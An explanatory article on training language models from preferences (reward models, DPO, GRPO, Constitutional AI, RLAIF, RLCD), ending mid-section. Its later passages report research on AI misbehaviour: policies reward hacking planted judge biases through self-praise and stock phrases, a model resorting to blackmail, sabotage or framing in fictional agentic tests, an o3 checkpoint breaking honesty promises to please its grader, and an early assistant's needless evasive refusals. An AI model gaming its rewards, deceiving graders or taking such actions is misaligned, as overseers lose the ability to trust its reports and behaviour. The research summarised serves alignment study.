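# Training language models on contrastive and self-generated preferences: the methods, their claims and the evidence

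## Where preference labels come from and how they train a model

Preference training is a stage of language model development in which the model learns from comparisons between responses. Developers collect two responses to a prompt, such as a user's question, and mark the better one as *chosen* and the other as *rejected*. Training on many thousands of these preference pairs makes the model more likely to write text like the chosen responses and less likely to write text like the rejected ones. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people mark the better response. RLHF was first used on control problems and became widely known with the release of ChatGPT.

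Human labels are expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) puts the price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and that of a comparison by a language model at under a cent. Since 2022, researchers have tried several ways to replace human labelers. Some ask a language model which response is better, a method called AI feedback or RLAIF. Others produce the two responses in a way that lets them guess the better one in advance, which is called a label by construction. For example, if a model is told to be harmless when it writes one response and harmful when it writes the other, the first is probably more harmless, and nobody has to read either to label them.

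### Supervised fine-tuning

After its initial training on large amounts of text, a language model only continues the text it is given. Given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with more questions about capitals. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it to answer instead. Developers collect prompts with example responses, which people or a stronger model can write, and train the model to reproduce the responses token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training tries to lower the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example response.

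SFT raises the probability of the text it is given but includes no examples of what to avoid. Preference training adds these negative examples, using losses that depend on a comparison between examples, which Lambert calls *contrastive*. SFT nearly always comes first, because preference training works poorly on a model that cannot yet follow instructions.

### From pairs to scores

A pair records only that one response beat another. To turn such records into something a model can learn from, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of A beating B depends only on the difference between the scores:

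$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and $\sigma(0.8)$ is about 0.69, so A wins 69% of the time. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same 69%, and equal scores would give 50%.

A reward model supplies these scores. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and a response. Training shows it pairs and minimises

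$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If A, which scores 1.2, is labelled as the chosen response, the loss is 0.37. If B is wrongly labelled as the chosen response, the loss is 1.17, and the gradient on the score difference is more than twice as large (0.69 against 0.31). When the reward model already orders a pair correctly, a wrong label therefore has a larger effect on training than a right one. This matters for any method that labels pairs by a rule of thumb, since some fraction of those labels will be wrong.

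The loss is the same whether a label came from a person's considered judgement or an automatic guess. It also doesn't depend on how much better the chosen response was, so a pair of nearly identical responses counts as much as a pair with one excellent and one dreadful response, unless the developers add a margin.

### Training the policy

The language model in training is called the policy. In the standard procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, lay out in three phases, SFT comes first, then the reward model, then reinforcement learning. In this last phase the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity to maximise is

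$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi_\theta$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the model from before this phase, the reference model. The second term is the KL penalty. For a single response it comes to $\beta$ times the logarithm of how many times more probable the response has become. A response that the policy now writes 20 times as often as the reference model did has a logarithm of 3.0, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it loses 0.3 points of reward. The penalty exists because a reward model is accurate only on text resembling its training data. Without it the policy can drift off to where the scores mean little, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

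The usual algorithm for this phase has been proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO takes the ratio of each token's probability under the updated policy to its probability under the version that wrote the response. It clips this ratio to a narrow band around 1, which, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains, removes the incentive to move further in that step. The KL penalty separately limits the policy's total distance from where it started. PPO also needs a baseline to distinguish a good response from an ordinary response to an easy prompt. A second network, the value model, learns to predict the reward to come at each token, and PPO reinforces tokens according to how far the outcome exceeded the prediction. The value model is typically about as large as the policy, so PPO uses a lot of memory.

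DPO, direct preference optimization, removes both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy that maximises the objective above is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Take the scores 1.2 and 0.4 again, with $\beta = 0.1$. The best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by $e^{0.8/0.1} = e^{8}$, or about 3,000. One can also read the formula backwards. If a policy has raised the odds of A against B by a factor of 3,000, it behaves as though A scored 0.8 higher. Up to a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt, the score of a response is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and the constant cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only differences. Putting this into the reward model's loss gives the DPO loss:

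$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{chosen}} \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\text{rejected}} \mid x)}\right)$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the implied chance that the chosen response wins is 50%. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. A 200-token response becomes about 3,000 times as probable if each of its tokens becomes only about 4% more probable.

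DPO is much simpler to run than PPO, which is largely why small research groups use it. Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or outperformed PPO at summarisation and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. Lambert reports that it did slightly worse than reinforcement learning in later controlled comparisons, though he thinks the choice of data matters far more than the choice of algorithm. DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and in practice training often has the odd effect of lowering the probability of both, with the rejected one's falling faster. Researchers do not understand well where the lost probability goes.

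*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, group relative policy optimization, as a lighter alternative to PPO that drops the value model. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses (64 in the original work), scores them, and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Each response's advantage, which determines how strongly to reinforce or discourage it, is its reward minus that mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If three of four responses earn a reward of 1 and the fourth earns 0, the three get an advantage of about +0.58 and the fourth about −1.73. If all four earn the same reward, their advantages are zero and the rewards provide no training signal for that prompt. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, though many later users switch the penalty off.

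PPO and GRPO train on responses the policy has just generated, whereas the original form of DPO trains on a fixed dataset. Training on fresh responses can work better. *DeepSeekMath* reports that, for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, SFT on correct answers sampled from the current policy at first did about as well as SFT on correct answers from the starting model. It did clearly better later, as the policy moved away from the starting model.

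### Reward hacking

All of these algorithms raise a measured reward, which never quite matches what developers want. Reward hacking means raising that reward without improving what it was meant to measure, or while making it worse. For example, a policy may learn to write long, confident-sounding answers that score well but don't help users, or to repeat rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly.

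Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. A policy that hacks its reward can score well on new prompts too, because the scoring itself is at fault. Detecting this requires a second measure that was not used in training. Lambert describes an experiment by Anthropic researchers who split a set of preference pairs in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and used the other only to check it. The two sets of scores rose together up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, scores from the reward model used in training kept rising, but the gains no longer carried over to the other. Since both reward models had learned from the same kind of data, they probably shared some errors, which this check would have missed.

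### Context distillation

A developer can often get better behaviour from a model without any training, by putting an instruction or some good examples in its prompt. Context distillation makes such an effect permanent: it trains the model to behave without the instruction as it does with it. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which introduced the technique, writes the loss as

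$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\right)$$

where $C$ is the fixed context, $p_0$ the original model, $p_\theta$ the model in training and $X$ ordinary text. The original model reads the text with the context in front of it, the trained model reads the text alone, and training pulls the second set of next-token predictions toward the first. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the recipe was to store the original model's 50 most probable next tokens at each position and train against those.

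Context distillation transfers the behaviour that a prompt produces, which training on the prompt's text would not do. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list will not start a new text with 64, because it has learned only that such lists are common. The transfer was slightly lossy in the 2021 work, where the prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. Human raters preferred the model that still had the conversations in its prompt to the distilled one about 53% of the time.

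The technique matters here because it doesn't use a stronger model. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) stresses that teacher and student begin as the same network and differ only in their input. One model can therefore produce both texts for a comparison by answering under two prompts, and if one prompt is better than the other, the comparison needs no separate labeling.

### Who writes the responses and who labels them

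The methods differ in who produces the two responses and who decides which is better, two roles that are easily confused. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) distinguish the *teacher*, which writes responses for SFT, from the *critic*, which chooses the better of two responses. Popular recipes of the time used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the stronger GPT-4 as the critic, and the feedback step seemed to bring large gains. When Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 as the teacher instead, plain SFT on its responses matched or beat the whole pipeline with feedback, so much of the apparent value of the preferences had come from using a weak teacher.

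One model can write both responses in a pair by being sampled twice on the same prompt. The differences are then often small, and someone has to look for them. Developers can instead choose how the responses differ by giving one model two different prompts. When two models of unequal ability write the responses, they differ in general quality.

Preference labels can come from a person or from a judge, meaning a language model prompted to score responses or choose between them. *Lecture 7*, from a course by Lambert that accompanies the textbook, gives the rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while model labels have low noise and high bias. Judges tend to favour long answers and answers that resemble their own, and training on many more of their labels does not average out these biases. Labels can also be assigned by construction, based on which of two sources produced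 each response. This requires no judge and no work beyond writing the responses, but it rewards every difference between the sources, including unintended ones such as length. The model's own probabilities can also provide labels, for instance through a check of whether a response is more probable under a good prompt than under a bad one. For problems with a single final answer, one can also use a majority vote, sampling many solutions and treating the most common answer as correct.

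| Method | Who produces the responses | What decides which is better | What training uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | One model, one prompt | A judge that reads written principles | Pairs |
| RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) | One model, two opposite prompts | Label by construction | Pairs |
| DLMA (direct large model alignment) | One model, two opposite prompts | The model's own probabilities | Pairs |
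| Self-Rewarding Language Models | One model, one prompt | The same model, acting as judge | Pairs |
| Delta learning | Two models of unequal ability | Label by construction | Pairs |
| Open Character Training | Two models, one with a description of the desired character in its prompt | Label by construction | Pairs |
| Self-Rewarded Training | One model, one prompt, many samples | Majority vote on the final answer | A reward for each response |
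| On-policy self-distillation | One model, which writes without seeing the solution | The same model's probabilities once it sees the solution | A target for each token |

Every method in the table still involves people. They wrote the principles and the opposite prompts, and chose which two models to set against each other, but they no longer compare responses one by one.

The last two methods in the table have no explicit pairs, but they still learn from comparisons. In Self-Rewarded Training, only responses that agree with the majority receive a reward, so an algorithm of GRPO's type makes those responses more likely and the others less likely. The majority vote therefore labels one group of responses as preferred to the other. On-policy self-distillation is closely related to context distillation. The model writes a response, then recomputes the probability of each token with extra information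 in its prompt, such as a worked solution. Training raises the probability of tokens that look more likely with the extra information and lowers it for those that look less likely, so the contrast between the two prompts applies to single tokens instead of whole responses. Both methods share a risk with all self-generated labels. When the majority is wrong or the model misinterprets the solution, training reinforces the mistake without a person there to notice it.

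## Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from AI feedback

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI in December 2022 as a way to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harm. Its previous assistant had learned from crowdworkers' labels and had become evasive because the crowdworkers favoured evasive replies to harmful prompts. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced those labels with a short list of written principles, called a constitution, and a language model that applied them. They wanted an assistant that turns down harmful requests but explains why, and a training objective that people could read, since nobody can summarise tens of thousands of separate labels.

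### Critique and revision

The method starts with a model trained with RLHF only to be helpful, so it complies with many harmful requests. Bai and colleagues gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user wants to hack into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a made-up app. The researchers then ask the model to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer, and it writes a critique saying that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. Next, they ask it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and it advises against the hacking and warns of legal trouble. The resulting training example contains only the original question and the revised answer.

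Each principle has one instruction for the critique and one for the revision. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles in what they describe as a rather ad hoc way, and many were near-duplicates. The model revised each answer four times, using a randomly drawn principle each time. It sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, so the researchers added worked examples to its prompt.

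The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Reward models trained on human labels gave each further revision a higher score for harmlessness and a lower one for helpfulness. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions improved on the original answers. Skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision made almost no difference with large models, though small models did better with critiques. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores. For the largest model, most of the benefit seems to have come from asking for a less harmful answer.

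The researchers then ran SFT on a pretrained model, using the revisions from all four rounds. They mixed in ordinary answers from the helpful model to keep the new model useful.

### Labels from written principles

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same harmful prompt, and a judge chooses between them. The judge is usually a pretrained model with no assistant training. Its prompt contains the conversation, one principle drawn at random from another set of 16, and the two responses as options A and B. One principle is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

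The label is not a plain verdict for A or B. Bai and colleagues took the probabilities that the judge gave to the two options and rescaled them to sum to 1. If A gets a probability of $p$, the reward model's loss for the pair becomes

$$-p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - (1-p) \log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

For a label $p$, the loss is lowest when $r_A - r_B = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best score difference is therefore 0.41 for a label of 0.6 and 4.6 for a label of 0.99. With a hard label of 1, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the difference grows. Soft labels gave much better results than hard ones, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, so that roughly 70% of the answers to which it gave a probability of 70% were right.

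In a variant, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing. This made it more accurate, but its labels were nearly always close to 0 or 1 because the reasoning tended to end by naming the winner. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. Bai and colleagues fixed this by clamping every label to the range from 0.4 to 0.6. With a KL coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of the better response by $e^{0.41/0.1}$, or about 58, for a label of 0.6, compared with about $10^{20}$ for a label of 0.99.

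Constitutional AI replaced only the human labels for harmlessness, and people still provided much of the data. The judge labelled all 182,831 harmlessness comparisons used to train the reward model, while humans labelled all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. The helpful model that wrote the critiques and revisions had also been trained on human helpfulness labels. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a language model generated the rest from examples.

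### The 2022 results

Crowdworkers compared the models in open-ended conversations, and Bai and colleagues converted their choices into scores with Elo, the chess rating system, which makes the same assumption as the Bradley-Terry model. At 52 billion parameters, the model trained with AI labels was more harmless than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm, and this was also true at any given level of helpfulness. It was almost never evasive. The model that had only been through SFT on revisions was less harmless than the human-labelled one, so reinforcement learning contributed a lot to harmlessness.

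The comparison with human labels was unfair, though, because the standard for harmlessness changed between training and testing. The human labels for harm dated from the period when crowdworkers rewarded evasiveness, but for the new tests the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Bai and colleagues suspected that this change caused the human-labelled model's harmlessness rating to fall late in training. On a separate measure, which predicted how successful a human attacker would consider an attempt to provoke harm, the human-labelled model kept improving throughout, as did the models trained with AI labels.

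Too much training also led to reward hacking. The policy became overly harsh toward people who asked harmful questions, or added stock reassurance to its answers, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory responses seemed to help, but the researchers judged this only by reading samples.

### AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, made the missing direct comparison between human and AI feedback. They took existing sets of response pairs with human labels, had a language model label the same pairs again, and trained one reward model on each set of labels. The labelling model was the largest version of Google's PaLM 2, and the policy was the smallest. The labelling prompt asked which response was better, sometimes with detailed rating instructions like those given to human labellers, but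 it included no constitution. The study therefore tests AI feedback in general rather than the use of written principles.

Human raters preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the SFT baseline 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. They preferred the policy trained on human labels to the baseline 73% and 64% of the time, and the differences between the two policies were not statistically significant. When raters compared the two policies directly, they preferred each about equally often. On harmful prompts, they judged 88% of responses harmless for the policy trained on AI labels, 76% for the one trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. They rated each response only as harmless or harmful, so a policy could have scored higher by refusing more often.

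Lee and colleagues showed the AI judge each pair in both orders because it tended to prefer a response based on its position, a bias that was stronger in small judges. On summaries, the judge agreed with the human label 78% of the time, which they compared with 73–77% agreement between humans. The comparison somewhat favours the judge, because they measured its agreement only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

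A weaker judge agreed with people much less often, but this harmed the policy surprisingly little. The smallest PaLM 2 matched the human label on only 62.7% of the summary pairs, yet raters still preferred a policy trained on its labels to the baseline 68% of the time. A reward model averages over many labels, so it can learn from labels that are individually unreliable, provided that the errors aren't all in the same direction.

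Lee and colleagues also tried removing the reward model and having the judge score each response from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced by training with a reward model built from the same judge's labels. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and the trained policy beat the starting policy 66% of the time. Self-Rewarding Language Models repeated this self-judging over several rounds.

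These figures come from models of 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about current ones. They show that, at least on these tasks, labels from a model can replace human labels in the same procedure without an obvious loss. It was still unclear whether the procedure itself was worth running.

### Imitating the stronger model instead

Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI feedback adds anything to plain SFT. They used language models not only as teacher and critic but also as an evaluator to assess the finished model. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of user conversations with ChatGPT, and the students were open models from the Llama, Mistral, Mixtral, Yi and DeepSeek families.

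One group of students trained by SFT on all of the prompts. The other group used 10% of the prompts for SFT and the remaining 90% for AI feedback, with DPO. The small SFT share did little harm, because SFT data beyond that point barely improved the model. Sharma and colleagues gave AI feedback further advantages. Each pair contained one response from the teacher and one from the student, which worked better than two from the student. The critic and the evaluator were the same model with the same prompt, so the feedback trained the student on the same preferences that were used to score it. The score was the share of 805 instructions on which the evaluator preferred the student's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

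With GPT-3.5 as the teacher and GPT-4 as the critic, feedback raised this win rate by more than ten percentage points for most students, though by far less for Llama 7B, the weakest. But SFT alone on GPT-4's responses did at least as well for every student, and the result was similar when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 was both teacher and critic, the feedback stage added little or nothing to SFT.

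A toy problem with 100 possible answers suggests why. Suppose the teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. The critic can only choose among the student's answers, so if nearly all of them are mediocre, training reinforces the best of those. Imitating the teacher takes the student to the 80th percentile. Training on feedback can do better only if the student sometimes produces answers better than the teacher's. The toy problem doesn't explain everything, because how much a student gains also seems to depend partly on the student itself. Llama 7B did not improve much when it trained on pairs with responses from the better Mistral 7B (its win rate went from 45.0% to 47.6%), while Mistral did nearly as well on Llama's pairs as on its own (68.5% against 71.1%).

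The finding applies most directly to pipelines with a strong outside critic, where someone could ask the critic for its own answers. The original Constitutional AI had no such model to imitate, because its judge and policy were of the same generation. The evaluation also measured only how well student models followed instructions, not harmlessness, where a judge may recognise a bad answer more reliably than the policy avoids one. Bai and colleagues had found that the full method produced a clearly more harmless model than SFT on revised responses, though the reinforcement learning stage also had nearly a million extra prompts and the human helpfulness labels. Sharma and colleagues did not extend their conclusion to human feedback, since people find it much easier to choose between answers than to write excellent ones.

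### Constitutional AI on small open models

Most outside tests of the original recipe have used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) ran both stages on Llama 3-8B, using DPO instead of PPO. Training used about 10,000 critique-and-revision examples and then 5,000 labelled pairs. The share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 71% to 42%. The average score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation in two turns, also fell, from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn.

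The trained model also began to repeat itself, sometimes ending an answer with the same polite farewell over and over. Zhang traced this to the revisions, many of which ended in repeated emojis, a pattern the model learned to imitate during SFT. Zhang takes this as evidence that self-improvement emerges only in larger models. One run on one model can't support so broad a claim, and a filter for repeated text might have prevented the problem. The process also wasn't pure self-improvement, since GPT-4o labelled the pairs. Zhang compared only the starting and final models, so it is unclear how much of the gain in harmlessness came from those labels and how much from the revisions.

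Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested critique and revision without training on four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first removed the models' tendency to refuse, by suppressing a single direction in their internal activations, so that any improvement would come from the critique, and then gave each model 90 harmful prompts. The two models built on Llama improved most, and the one that also reasons before answering gave no harmful revised answers in several categories. Llama 3.1 often identified the problem but only added a warning and left the harmful content in place. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 frequently failed to identify any harm, and some critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful answer.

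The researchers attribute this to differences between model families, but their own preparation of the models may be partly responsible. Removing refusals lowered Qwen2.5's score on a test of everyday moral judgement from 73.7% to 53.7%, close to guessing, while the Llama models' scores barely changed. Qwen2.5 could still identify harm fairly well in multiple-choice questions. Constitutional AI uses open-ended critiques in its first stage and a choice between A and B in its second, so a small model might be usable as a judge even when its critiques are poor. However, Lee and colleagues' 62.7% suggests that a judge of that size may be unreliable. RLCD doesn't need a judge because it assigns labels by construction.

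The labels a constitution produces also depend on which model applies it and how. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) applied a fixed list of principles to response pairs in two ways, with a language model as judge and with a majority vote. The two methods agreed on only 73% of the pairs, where coin-flipping would give about 50%. Different language models also agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 81% for repeated votes by the same model. These differences weaken the claim that a short list of principles makes the training objective transparent.

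### What companies now do with written principles

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its constitution, a list of standalone principles, with a long document that explains the reasons behind the behaviour it wants, on the theory that a model that has learned the reasons will cope better with situations that no rule covers. Anthropic uses the new constitution at several stages of training. Its model, Claude, uses the document to write conversations and responses for training and to rank possible responses. The ranking is the part closest to the 2022 method.

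Revision has remained important. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with a failure in Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional tests where the model worked on its own and could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone, it took such actions 22% of the time. SFT on about 10,000 examples of declining very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on a much smaller dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice, reduced it to about 1%.

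To build that dataset, Claude answered each user under a prompt to follow the constitution, then reread the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote its answer. Leaving out the rewrite raised the rate from about 1% to 19%, almost back to its starting level. Because the rest of the pipeline stayed the same, this is good evidence that the rewriting mattered, although the models and tests all came from one company. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe these methods would stop a model from learning to hack its reward where training encourages it.

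OpenAI has a comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI states there that it trains its models to follow the document's principles, and that its released models do not yet fully do so. It elsewhere describes the document as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance. Public projects have also adopted the practice. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the developers of the Swiss open model Apertus aligned it with principles derived from Swiss constitutional values.

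### Reward hacking against a biased judge

Lambert recounts that AI judges, first used to produce cheap preference labels, now also supply rewards during reinforcement learning. They score each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria. This extends reinforcement learning to tasks such as medical advice or creative writing, where no program can check the answer, but it also lets the judge's biases directly affect the policy.

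In ordinary training it is hard to tell how much damage this does, because nobody knows the true quality of the responses and a judge has many biases at once. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting biases of their own. They used one judge to score each response against the rubric and another to check for a single irrelevant feature. The reward was

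$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The policy saw only the total, while the researchers could follow both parts. They tried four features: particular words, phrases of blessing (which they call tone), praise of the response by itself, and a particular layout. With two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench for medical questions, this gave eight runs. All used GRPO on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

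The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight runs. On both datasets, it learned to use the favoured words and to praise itself. It also learned to use the favoured layout on VerInstruct and to add blessings on HealthBench. It did not learn to add blessings on VerInstruct or to use the favoured layout on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suspect that these features were too rare in the policy's normal output for it to learn them in the time available.

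| Training data | Planted bias | Step at which hacking began | Score on the matching benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Before training | – | 31.7 |
| VerInstruct | None | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | Words | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | Before training | – | 42.8 |
| HealthBench | None | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 43.2 |
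| HealthBench | Words | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 36.1 |

The scores for the models trained on VerInstruct come from IFBench, a separate test of instruction following, and the other scores come from HealthBench's own measure. All three hacked runs on VerInstruct ended with lower scores than the untrained model. On HealthBench, the runs with favoured words and blessings still achieved a small part of the normal gain, and only the self-praise run ended below the untrained model.

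Self-praise did the most harm on both datasets and was the last feature to appear. A check for problems after 400 steps would have found none. The first 60 steps, before any hacking, offer a plausible explanation for the delay. For that period, Wang and colleagues compared the odds of finding each feature in successful responses with the odds of finding it in failed ones. On VerInstruct, the ratio for favoured words was 1.09, so training that reinforced good responses also reinforced the words. For self-praise it was 0.53, so ordinary training at first worked against it. On each dataset, features with a higher ratio took hold earlier.

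Tests that rely on another judge can miss the damage. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising model from VerInstruct scored 10.5, above both the untrained model (10.3) and the one trained without a planted bias (8.5). The benchmark's judge may also favor self-praising answers. Monitors that looked at one training step at a time also missed three of the six hacked runs. An AI agent that could compare early responses with late ones detected all six, and its estimates of when hacking began were off by 20 steps on average.

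The planted biases were cruder than natural ones, so the experiment doesn't measure how often hacking occurs with ordinary judges. A bonus of 0.5 is large when a rubric score above 0.5 counts as success, though the policy picked up the features in the same order when the researchers varied the bonus between 0.3 and 1.0. The experiment shows that a policy can find a consistent bias without any hint that it exists, and that this can't be detected from the judge's rising scores. The stock reassurance that Bai and colleagues saw in 2022 looks like the same process with a bias that nobody had planted.

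A policy may also learn to pursue a grader's approval in general. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found this in models taken from different stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. The study used invented documents to change what each model believed its grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

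## RLCD and its pairs from opposite prompts

RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation) produces preference pairs without a judge. A language model answers each prompt twice, once with a hint to behave well and once with a hint to behave badly, and the answer written under the good hint is automatically labelled as preferred. Yang, Klein and colleagues from Meta AI and two Californian universities introduced the method in *RLCD* (2023), which appeared at ICLR in 2024.

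RLCD was motivated by a weakness of AI feedback with small models. When two responses are about equally good, a small model judging them picks a winner more or less at random. Context distillation uses a prompt to steer the response in a known direction, but it produces only one response, so training has nothing to compare it with. RLCD combines the steering prompts of context distillation with the response pairs of AI feedback.

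### The two prompts

Yang and colleagues used pretrained models and plain-text training conversations in which "Assistant" and a colon introduced each reply. To steer the last reply, they put a short description in parentheses before the final colon. For harmlessness, one pair of descriptions was "(law-abiding, ethical response)" in the positive prompt and "(illegal, unethical response)" in the negative one. The model then wrote a reply that would plausibly follow the description.

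In one training conversation, a user asks how to ruin someone's reputation, gets a few suggestions, and then wants to spread a serious accusation. Under the positive prompt, LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, generated the reply "That's a bad idea for multiple reasons. First of all, it's probably false." Under the negative prompt, it generated "By all means, please do, even though there's absolutely no justification for the claim." The researchers also sampled two replies under the ordinary prompt. Both helped the user, one by suggesting a tweet and the other by suggesting a vaguer insult. The judge gave the vaguer insult a probability of 0.577, which was further from 0.5 than its scores for most pairs.

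The two prompts should differ as much as possible in the target attribute and as little as possible in everything else. The need for the close match follows from the way the labels arise. Let $p_+(y)$ and $p_-(y)$ be the probabilities that the model writes response $y$ under the positive and the negative prompt. Given two responses $a$ and $b$, one from each prompt, the chance that $a$ came from the positive one is

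$$\frac{p_+(a)\,p_-(b)}{p_+(a)\,p_-(b) + p_-(a)\,p_+(b)} = \sigma\big(s(a) - s(b)\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}$$

This has the form of the Bradley-Terry model, so a perfectly trained reward model would give each response the score $s(y)$, up to a constant. A response that is eight times as likely under the positive prompt as under the negative one scores $\log 8$, or about 2.1. The score doesn't depend on why the likelihoods differ, so a response can score highly for being polite as easily as for being harmless.

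Yang and colleagues had this problem with politeness. The principles in Constitutional AI often mention politeness, but when the RLCD descriptions did too, the policy quickly learned to begin most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so the researchers removed many of these mentions. In another experiment, they used descriptions that concerned only harmlessness, and the policy often gave replies unrelated to the conversation, since an irrelevant reply is rarely harmful.

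For the main experiments, the researchers wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, modelled on the 16 principles that Bai and colleagues had used for labelling, and drew one pair at random each time. They used a single pair for helpfulness and three for story outlines. The outline pairs contrasted interesting twists with a generic story, proper formatting with bad formatting, and the user's premise with a slightly different topic. The wording within the outline pairs matched less closely. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the researchers also gave the assistant's earlier replies the opposite description to strengthen the contrast.

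### From pairs to a policy

Yang and colleagues then followed the standard procedure. They trained a reward model on the pairs, starting from the same pretrained model, and used PPO with a KL penalty to train the policy. Every label was a hard 1 or 0 because RLCD has no judge to supply probabilities. The harmlessness and helpfulness tasks each had slightly more than 40,000 training conversations, and the outline task had 40,000 story premises.

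The researchers tried several KL penalty strengths and PPO training lengths, and kept the combination that their own reward model scored highest on 1,000 validation prompts. This avoided relying on a stronger model, but it could have favoured a policy that had learned to exploit the reward model's quirks. For outlines, where they had seen the policy deteriorate early, they fixed training at 20 PPO steps, or about 10,000 sampled responses.

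### Cleaner labels, easier examples

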